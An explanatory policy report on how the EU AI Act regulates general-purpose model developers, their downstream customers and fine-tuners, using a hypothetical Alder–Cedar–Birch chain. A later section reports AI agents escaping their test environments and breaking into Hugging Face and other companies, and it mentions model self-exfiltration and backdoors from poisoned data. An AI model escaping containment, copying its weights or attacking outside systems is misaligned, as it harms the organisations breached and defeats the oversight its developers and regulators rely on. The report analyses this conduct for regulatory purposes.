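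*Recital 101* of the Act says model providers have "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain" because many downstream systems may depend on their models. Companies such as Cedar need to understand a model to build it into a product and to meet their own legal obligations. The recital therefore calls for documentation, and the European Commission expects Alder, as the model provider, to supply it without waiting for Cedar to ask.

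This is a good reason to make Alder share what it knows, but a weaker one for making it search for dangers and reduce them, as providers in the systemic-risk class must. If nobody at Alder has tested the model in Portuguese, no document will mention the two medicines. Justifying the heavier duties therefore depends on the rest of the argument, especially the premise that Alder is best placed to look for dangers.

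Developers have disclosed little voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as where their training data came from and how people use their models. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

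Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero in the category covering basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters to Cedar because a model's training data may have included the questions in a medical exam. A high score on that exam would then partly reflect memorization, and the model might do worse on a nurse's question.

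The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline, since the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several stricter. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

The index counts only public information, so Cedar may learn more from a contract or from the documents the Act now requires. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because their customers ask more questions. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored only slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque subjects. The index supports the premise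 that downstream developers cannot inspect how most of the leading models were made.

### Harm that depends on the setting

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that developers cannot make a model safe by itself. A phishing email persuades the reader to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so Alder could not prevent phishing emails without also preventing honest ones. Similarly, most of the questions that someone making a biological weapon would ask are about ordinary laboratory work.

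Safety test results also depend on the setting. *SAGE* (2025) gives the example of a self-harm test that can produce different results for a plain model and a cooking assistant. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) draws on research arguing that benchmark scores often fail to predict how a model performs in use. Even *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which argued for rules on the most capable models, accepts that harm may depend "almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development".

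But only Alder can see some of the relevant context. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same mistake can be trivial in one place and catastrophic in another, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). One of their examples was scale, since a bad driver does less harm than a fleet of self-driving cars with the same flaw. Cedar knows that its app is on a children's ward, but Alder has a much better idea of how many other products use the model.

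Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim mainly to misuse. They set aside the danger that people rely on wrong medical or legal advice from a model, and say that studying models makes sense for such errors. Their essay therefore does not count against the case of the confused medicines. Even for misuse they make exceptions, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, concludes that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. That modest claim is enough to support duties on Alder.

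The essay's objection is harder to answer for the risks that the Code of Practice names first, because help with weapons or cyberattacks is misuse, and Alder often can't tell from a single question whether a user is a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. Moving the duty downstream would not solve this, since someone who uses Alder's own chatbot never deals with Cedar. Alder can at least see everything an account has asked over several weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of detection much easier than building safety into the model, and they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor misuse and report it. The host of a model behind an API is often its developer, so they object less to regulating developers than to what regulators ask developers to do.

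They also doubt that developers will look hard for misuse. A company that finds its model is useful to hackers may have no way to prevent that use, and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway, so it is better off not finding out. This is a good reason for a law that makes the company test for misuse, preferably with outside testers.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) objects more broadly that no test before release can guarantee how a model will behave afterwards, because nobody knows the mechanisms that govern its behaviour. If so, Cedar's tests can't guarantee it either, and shifting every duty to Cedar would gain nothing. The objection is a better argument for monitoring products after release. A hospital that notices the wrong medicine can tell Cedar, and Cedar can tell Alder, which can check whether the same thing happens in Spanish.

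CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, sees some use in making one company primarily responsible before release, to avoid duplicated work. Its example is the system's provider, which here would be Cedar. After release, when unforeseen harms appear, CERRE considers rigid roles counterproductive and wants the whole value chain to be accountable.

### Who can prevent a fault most cheaply

Under the least-cost avoider principle, from the economics of law, a duty should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose Alder could find and correct the confusion between the two medicines for €500,000, or each downstream company could spend €20,000 on a filter that checks every answer against a list of medicines. If a hundred products are exposed, the filters cost €2 million, four times as much as the correction. If only ten of those products ever discuss medicines, the filters cost €200,000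 and are cheaper. The two options cost the same at 25 products.

The principle therefore favours placing the duty on Alder when a fault matters in many kinds of product, and on Cedar when it matters in only a few. The sums also depend on the companies knowing about the fault. A filter works well against a known error, but a hundred companies would each have to discover the error first. Sometimes the cheapest arrangement is for Alder to find the fault and warn its customers, who then decide whether they need a filter.

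Sometimes others can prevent a harm at lower cost than either the model's developer or the company that builds on the model. Against phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor favour email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, run by email services and other companies. They note that such defences can cost the rest of society a lot. In their view, developers should morally bear some of these costs even though others run the defences, since developers profit from the beneficial uses, but the law has no tool to make them do so.

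A correction to the model can also make some products worse. Alder might train its model to refuse all questions about lethal doses, which would suit a public chatbot but not an app for nurses, who need to know which doses are dangerous. Alder could let approved medical customers switch the refusal off, but it would then rely on Cedar to know who is using the app, and part of the responsibility would return to Cedar.

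### A few developers, and the burden on them

The AI Office cannot inspect every product built on a language model. LexisNexis' *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* predicts that the EU's supervisors will concentrate on the leading model providers and investigate the whole chain only if something goes wrong. Probably only dozens of models have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while Hugging Face alone hosts well over a million models.

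This practical argument is the weakest of the five premises. It shows that authorities are more likely to enforce a rule for Alder than one for ten thousand companies like Cedar, but it does not show that the harm starts with Alder. Authorities will have to examine high-risk products in any case.

Rules for developers may also favour large companies, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost €5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns €10 billion and 10% for one that earns €50 million. The Act reduces this problem by reserving the heavier duties for the systemic-risk class, although cheaper computing will bring more small firms into that class. Exempting developers would shift the work to companies such as Cedar, which are often even smaller.

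These duties are harder to meet when a model is released openly. If Alder publishes the weights of a model in the systemic-risk class, it still has to reduce the risks, even though it can't control other people's copies. Alder may be safest not publishing the weights, but researchers and small companies would then lose a model they could study and adapt for free.

Narayanan and Kapoor would judge open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with other tools. They report that, under a framework they helped develop, the marginal risk was low for automated detection of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual sexual images. Such findings can change as models improve, so someone has to repeat the assessment for each new generation. Publishing the weights also does not make a developer open in other ways. In the transparency index, DeepSeek, Meta and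 Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30 points.

### The dispute of November 2023

Lawmakers fought over these questions in the last weeks of the negotiations on the Act. The Parliament had adopted its position that June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). It wanted rules for generative AI, including safeguards against illegal content. Spain, which then chaired the Council, later proposed a tiered approach with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. Those rules would require attempts to break a model's safeguards before release and external audits afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law.

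France, Germany and Italy opposed a separate tier for powerful models. In an informal negotiating paper circulated on 18 November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, they argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, with details such as the number of parameters, the intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no penalties at first. The EU could add them later, but only after an impact assessment and only if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the problem.

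The three governments were thinking partly of European industry. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to "play in the top AI league". Verfassungsblog attributes the paper to pressure from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Reuters reported that the Parliament had wanted a code that would at first bind only the major providers, most of them American. But the governments argued that the rules should bind everyone, including small firms, because customers might trust exempt European companies less.

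The Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only alongside legal obligations, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Developers would have to give their customers technical information, and models with systemic risk would face binding rules on evaluation, testing and cybersecurity. One parliamentary official told Euractiv (2023) that the governments' paper was "a declaration of war".

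Civil-society groups mostly sided with the Parliament. Amnesty International urged the three governments not to give in to the industry's claims that the law would stifle innovation. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* called for mandatory documentation of all foundation models. Six industry groups, including BSA and CCIA, complained that definitions were unclear and asked for co-regulation, in which companies help work out the rules.

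The final Act is a compromise. It has binding duties and a separate tier for powerful models, as the Parliament wanted, but keeps the code as a voluntary way to comply with those duties. The three governments were right about faults like Cedar's bad instruction, but their premise was too broad. Their own proposal included a model card with the results of bias studies, which is useful only if some faults are already in the model.

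The argument resumed in 2025, over how much the Code should demand. Benifei (2025), one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and other negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, asking her to reject any Code that failed to protect society against systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have helped weaken the draft, when the US government was attacking European technology rules. Most of the leading developers later signed the final Code, so the industry was no longer united against rules for models.

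### What happens if the law regulates only uses

The three governments' plan would have placed binding rules on uses of AI but few on the models themselves. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analysed such arrangements as a game between companies. They found that a weak rule that applies only to downstream developers can make products less safe than no rule.

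In the simplest version, Alder first gives its model some level of safety, b₀. Cedar then raises it to b₁ in the finished product. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If Alder receives a share δ of the revenue, the profits are:

Alder: δ × b₁ − b₀²

Cedar: (1 − δ) × b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

With equal shares, the formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety the law requires | Alder adds | Cedar adds | Finished product | Alder's profit | Cedar's profit |
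|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 from Cedar only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 from Alder, 1.00 from Cedar | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.40 that binds only Cedar lowers the product's safety from the 0.50 it reached without any law. Alder knows that Cedar has to reach 0.40, so Alder stops spending on safety, and Cedar does only what the law requires. When the law binds both companies, the product is twice as safe as with no law, and both earn more. They could not get this result with a simple promise, because Cedar acts last and would profit from doing less than it had agreed.

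For this version of the game, Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share the revenue, there is some weak rule for the downstream company that backfires. A rule can't backfire if it requires at least as much safety as there would be without regulation. In the game, safety is a single number, everyone obeys the law, and buyers reward safety, although real buyers often can't see how safe a product is. The result shows one way that rules for uses could fail, but gives little indication of how often they would. The Act's rules for high-risk uses may well be strict enough to avoid the problem. They are still necessary, because only Cedar and the hospital know that children are involved. But they don't cover every product, and most of them don't apply yet.

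**Liability law** would let a patient who received the wrong medicine claim compensation from whoever was at fault. One advantage is that a court can look at what actually happened. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) describes a poll for the campaign group Control AI in which more than 80% of 1,000 people in four EU countries wanted the companies that create AI models to be liable for damages.

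However, the patient would have to show whether the error came from Alder's model or Cedar's instructions, which would be difficult because the two companies hold the evidence. Someone rejected by a biased recruitment tool may never learn that there was a fault. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the developer owns. Narayanan and Kapoor write that how to divide liability for misuse is not yet well understood. Liability also applies after the harm is done, so it is a poor substitute for testing a model that might help someone make a weapon.

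**Contracts** could deal with some faults earlier. Cedar might ask Alder for a warning before each update, a promise to correct known errors, and compensation if Alder fails to correct them. The Act leaves plenty of room for such terms because, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, it has only a few specific rules on the commercial use of models along the value chain. But a small company can rarely negotiate terms with a large developer, and whoever downloads free weights usually has to accept the licence as it stands. Patients have no say in the contract. Contracts also work better when regulation supports them, because a company can more easily rely on a promise about safety if the law also requires what was promised.

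### Faults the argument covers well, and faults it does not

The argument for regulating the model itself is strongest for faults that begin in training, stay hidden from customers and affect many products, such as a backdoor from poisoned data or a factual error that many services repeat. It also applies to theft of the weights, which only the companies that hold them can prevent, and to dangerous abilities that appear in a new model before any customer has used it. In these cases, someone has to act before downstream companies receive the model.

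The argument is much weaker where several organisations create the risk together. Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can cause systemic risk, and the argument applies only to the first, the failure of a single widely used model. At the second level, models from different companies fail together. Alder can correct its own model, but it cannot see how its rivals' models will fail, so an authority has to compare the models.

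The third level concerns models built into large platforms. Hacker and colleagues cite the sexual images that xAI's Grok produced on the social network X without the consent of the people shown. A stricter model could have refused to make the images, but the platform controls how far they spread. At the fourth level, public institutions build AI into their decisions, as when police use biased predictions to decide where to patrol. Better documentation from the developer would help a little, but police would still have to change how they use the predictions.

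The argument for regulating the model hardly applies when the cause of harm is a bad instruction, an outdated database or the use of a model for a job it cannot do. It partly applies to discrimination in hiring, because the model may contain a bias, but the employer chooses the criteria and decides how much weight to give the score. It also partly applies to damage from fine-tuning, because Alder can make its safety training harder to undo, but Birch chooses the data that may undo it.

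## What these developers must do, and how the Commission checks

If Alder's model is in the systemic-risk class, Article 55 of the AI Act gives Alder four duties. It must evaluate the model, partly through adversarial testing, which means attacking the model to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model developers. And it must protect the model, and the machines that hold it, against theft and attack. Article 53 also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model for companies such as Cedar.

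Each duty helps with some of the ways a fault can spread and leaves others open.

| Duty | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Wrong answers and dangerous abilities that every product calling the model would share | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tries |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | Poisoned training data, or safety training that fine-tuning easily undoes | Faults in copies of the weights that others already hold |
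| Reporting serious incidents | A fault that appears first in one product and could appear in more | Harm that nobody traces back to the model |
| Cybersecurity | Theft of the weights, or tampering with them | Misuse of weights that Alder publishes itself |
| Documentation | Mistakes Cedar makes because it doesn't know the model's limits | Faults Alder doesn't know about |

Ordinary test questions are unlikely to reveal a backdoor created by poisoned training data, but checking where the data came from might. Article 55 therefore requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risks as well as the risks.

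Developers have to start protecting a model's weights before launch, because the weights are already worth stealing by then and nobody can recall a stolen copy. The European Commission's guidelines extend this protection to the model's whole lifecycle where appropriate.

### What a downstream company receives

Alder has to prepare two sets of documents. Annex XII of the Act lists what goes to companies that build on the model, and Annex XI lists what the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see.

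| Information | Cedar | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Training methods and main design choices | No | On request |
| Training compute and energy use | No | On request |
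| Results of evaluations and adversarial tests | No | On request |

The missing test results could matter most to Cedar. Suppose Alder has found that its model confuses medicine names in Portuguese. Annex XII does not list known errors among the required information, but Article 53 requires the documents to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. This error is clearly a limitation for a medical app, but Alder may not know that anyone is building one.

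Cedar would do better to ask Alder. Under the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, Alder should normally answer within 14 days if Cedar needs the information to understand the model or comply with the law. Alder can still protect its trade secrets.

Alder must also keep the documents up to date, but Annex XII doesn't require it to warn Cedar before a change, so Cedar may have no time to test its app.

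### How the Code turns the duties into steps

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a company first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks and who is responsible. It then takes each model through the same steps.

Suppose Alder is preparing a new model. Alder first identifies the risks to examine, which include the four that the Code names, one of which is cyber offence, and any others it considers systemic.

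To analyse this risk, Alder collects research, records of past incidents and expert opinion, and works out how an attack using the model might unfold. It then tests the model. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, with suitable tools and without its usual refusals, because a determined attacker would do the same. Alder uses this evidence to estimate how likely serious harm is and how bad it would be. It must also keep monitoring the model after launch, since users find things that testers missed.

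Next, Alder decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote in advance. Under the Code, these should include tiers, normally based on capabilities, and a safety margin. Alder might set a tier at the point where a model completes half of its simulated attacks on a company's network. The new model completes 30%, which is below that tier, but the margin is needed because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, a model with a 30% success rate succeeds at least once in five tries 83% of the time. The margin also allows for better tools that attackers may have next year.

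If the risk is too high, Alder has to reduce it and reassess the model, restrict the model, or keep it off the market. Alder might filter requests, give access only to vetted customers, or train the model to resist manipulation. Separate measures protect the weights from outsiders and Alder's own staff.

Finally, Alder sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its risk estimates, test results and reasons for going ahead. The report is normally due before the model goes on the market, although the Code allows up to 15 extra business days in some cases. Alder must update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, because the Act does not require a licence to launch a model.

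### Who judges the judge?

The procedure's weakest point is that Alder writes its own criteria. A company in a hurry could set each tier just above what its next model can do. But nobody has yet agreed on better limits, and the people who built a model often know best how it might fail.

As one check, the Code requires testing by independent external evaluators, but it makes exceptions, for example if a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. That could happen quite often, since the European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

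Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the best models had become harder to evaluate and that testers needed expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission has sent companies guidance on conducting external evaluations. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen also said that a company shouldn't put its system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, although she thought such statements might be partly marketing.

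### Deadlines for reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights outside the developer's control.

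The Act says only that reports must come without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines for those who have signed it:

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

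A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to an incident is enough to require a report. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

The reporting deadline is counted from the day the company learns of its model's involvement, which can be long after the harm. Suppose a patient dies on 1 March after a nurse gives a wrong dose shown in Cedar's app. The hospital traces the error to the app on 20 March, and Cedar traces it to the model and tells Alder on 5 April. Alder's first report is due on 15 April, 45 days after the death, and other hospitals may have received the same wrong dose in the meantime. Under the Code, signatories should give customers and users a way to report problems, but this helps only if Cedar suspects the model rather than the instructions Cedar gave it.

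### Who signed the Code

OpenAI, Google and several other leading developers have signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers of advanced models had signed the Code and were applying it by the summer of 2026.

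Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have the same legal duties. The guidelines expect them to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do. The same applies to a company that signs only part of the Code, for the chapters it left out. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may reduce a fine because of those commitments.

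Signing the Code therefore saves a company some trouble but doesn't prove compliance. The Act gives a stronger legal benefit, a presumption of conformity, to companies that follow harmonised European standards. The Code is a temporary tool until those standards exist.

Signing also hasn't always made companies open. In March 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger providers were also reluctant to provide the summary of training data, which the Act makes compulsory.

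### The Commission's powers

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a company's tests and safeguards with the company. If these don't settle the matter, the Commission has had four formal powers since 2 August 2026, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists by article:

1. It can request documents and other information (Article 91).
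2. It can evaluate the model and demand access to it (Article 92).
3. It can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine the company (Article 101).

An evaluation typically follows when the documents are not enough, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. The Commission can impose a fine before it reaches the third step. A company that gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation can be fined for that alone.

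The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

For a large developer, withdrawal could cost far more than the fine. It could also disrupt many businesses at once. If Alder had to switch off its API in Europe, Cedar's app and every other product that relied on the model would stop working the same day, so the Commission would cause the kind of correlated failure that worries financial regulators. Withdrawal would be less effective for published weights, because Alder can take down its own download page but can't recall the copies. The Commission will probably order withdrawal only when a model's faults would do more harm than a sudden interruption, and it may prefer to require a correction first.

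### How Cedar can complain

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain to the AI Office about a model's developer. Cedar would have to describe the facts, name the rules it thinks Alder broke and give its reasons. Mondaq notes that a complaint doesn't itself establish a breach, but a well-supported one can give the AI Office grounds to request information.

This route works better for missing documents than for hidden faults, because Cedar knows what it didn't receive. With a hidden fault, Cedar may see wrong answers without being able to show that Alder tested carelessly, and it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace.

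The AI Office opened a dedicated channel for these complaints in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A separate tool lets people who work with providers report violations securely. Members of the public can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that Alder builds on its own model. National authorities are responsible for Cedar's app because Cedar did not make the model.

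Those authorities are less ready. The deadline for member states to tell the Commission which body would be their single point of contact was August 2025, but only eight had reportedly done so by March 2026. A patient harmed by Cedar's app could struggle to find the right office.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent AI developers requests for information. They probably went out on Monday 24 August, the date given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Virkkunen said the requests had gone out "this week" in a Euractiv interview published on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

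One set of requests was about safety and security: how companies keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set was about copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions.

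Euractiv and Mondaq both report that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright. Her figures fit better with a Commission spokesman's count. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that count as more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia for both subjects together. Some leading developers may have received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

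Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv describes a two-stage procedure in which the Commission sends a second request if a company ignores the first, and can then fine it for not replying. Mondaq's account instead suggests that a company risks a fine for ignoring any request.

In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. She was probably referring to the August requests rather than a second round, since she mentioned the same subjects. The AI Office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. No fine or order to withdraw a model was publicly known by early December 2026.

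### The staff who have to check

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than four for each of the ten or so companies that received safety questions.

Figures for the whole office vary. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before August. In October, The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at around 125. The office has not necessarily shrunk, since the sources may have counted differently. According to Forkast, it was also recruiting about 40 contract staff, including technologists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September.

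The staff can draw on the 60 members of the scientific panel and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. But Benifei, the Parliament negotiator, considers the staffing nowhere near enough. A single large laboratory can assign hundreds of people to one model, which supports his view.

Limited access to models can also hinder the Commission's checks. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and that an EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, but a fine is an awkward remedy if the US government has forbidden the company to grant it. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, a German trade publication.

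### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models were involved, including its flagship, Sol. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

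These cases combined two risks named in the Code, loss of control and cyber offence. The harm did not spread along a value chain, because the models attacked Hugging Face directly and would have done so even if no other company had built on them. But Hugging Face also supplies models, so an intruder who altered those stored there could affect many products.

Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post, according to 高. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both may be true if the notification came after the post. The Code's five-day deadline seems to apply, since serious incidents under the guidelines include cyberattacks related to a model. The phrase "related to the model" is broad enough to cover an attack by a model on someone else, though a thief's attack on the model is the more obvious case.

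### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act seems not to, because it excludes work done before a model reaches the market, both in its definition of a general-purpose AI model and in Article 2(8). Benifei and three other members of the Parliament have argued that the current rules don't apply to this phase and leave Europeans unprotected.

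The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law applies to "any provider, starting from the testing phase", if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen has also argued that the rules cover a model's lifecycle. The Commission interprets that lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, months before launch.

The wording of Articles 52 and 55 of the Act gives the Commission's position some support. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use, and Article 52 requires early notification.

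The same words could be read more narrowly, to mean that a developer breaks the law only if it launches a model without having dealt with the risks of developing it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, describes the duty in roughly these terms. On this reading, if Alder's model escaped in March and Alder launched it in June, the Commission could not object until June. If Alder instead abandoned the model in April, it might never have breached the Act.

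Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system used for its intended purpose. An agent's unplanned escape and attack on a real company happens outside the laboratory, but it hardly fits the rest of that definition.

The answer therefore depends on which model escaped:

| Model under test | Does the Act apply? |
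|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Yes, because further work on it belongs to the same lifecycle |
| Unreleased, but meant for the EU market | Probably, though the point is disputed |
| Never meant for the market | Probably not, unless the company's internal use counts as placing it on the market |

If European customers could already use Sol in July, the Commission's case over that model is fairly strong, regardless of the other model's status. For unreleased models meant for sale, the Commission has the better argument about what lawmakers wanted, but the exclusions they wrote favor the developer, so a court might well hesitate to impose a fine.

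The Commission can avoid part of the problem by looking at the company as well as the model that escaped. A developer such as OpenAI already sells models in Europe and must keep those secure. An escape during testing is evidence about the staff, computers and precautions that also protect those models. The August requests covered security and monitoring in general, so companies can't easily refuse to answer by saying that one model was unreleased.

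This doesn't help with a laboratory that has nothing on the European market. Anyone it harmed would have to rely on other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection. The EU has shelved a proposal that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for harm. Lawmakers could close the gap by stating in the Act that the duties on security and incident reporting begin with pre-training. Otherwise the question will probably stay open until the Commission penalises a company for something that happened during a test and the company challenges the penalty in court.

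## Who answers for a model after another company changes it

Alder's duties cover the model that Alder released. If Birch fine-tunes that model on medical texts and sells the result, responsibility for the new version is less clear. Recital 97 of the AI Act states that companies can modify general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when the modifying company becomes the new model's provider.

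The European Commission's guidelines fill this gap by treating a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant difference is that the change used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

The rule covers companies that act independently. If Alder pays Birch to fine-tune the model on Alder's behalf, the result is still Alder's model. Responsibility is less clear if Birch sends its data to Alder's API and the training happens on Alder's computers. The Commission would decide case by case who made the change, and control over the weights may be an important factor. Alder controls the weights here, so Alder might have to treat Birch's version as part of its own model.

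### How far ordinary fine-tuning is from the limit

Suppose Alder's model has 400 billion parameters and took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Birch fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of medical text. By the formula 6 × P × D, Birch uses:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

The limit is a third of Alder's total, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 50,000 times what Birch's run used. On the Commission's assumptions about an H100 chip, and at the 2024 price of $1.80 an hour, the computing for Birch's run costs about $240, and a run at the limit would cost about $12 million.

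Birch trains the same number of parameters as Alder did, so the rule depends only on how much data each company used. To exceed the limit, Birch would need more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the 15 trillion that Alder used. A collection of medical texts is unlikely to come anywhere near that size.

Birch may not know Alder's total, because the Act doesn't require Alder to give it to downstream companies. If Birch can't estimate the total either, the Commission replaces it with one of the thresholds for classifying models:

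| What Birch knows | Limit for Birch | Compared with Birch's run |
|---|---|---|
| Alder used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 | 50,000 times more |
| Only that the model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 (a third of 10^25) | 14,000 times more |
| Only that the model is general-purpose, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) | 140 times more |

The fallback is usually stricter than the true limit. A much larger run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would make Birch a provider if it didn't know Alder's total, but not if it did. If Alder keeps its total secret, its customers can therefore take on legal duties they would not otherwise have.

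The Commission doesn't explain how to count changes by several companies in a row. If five companies each trained the model further with a fifth of Alder's compute, they would together double the total without any of them exceeding one third.

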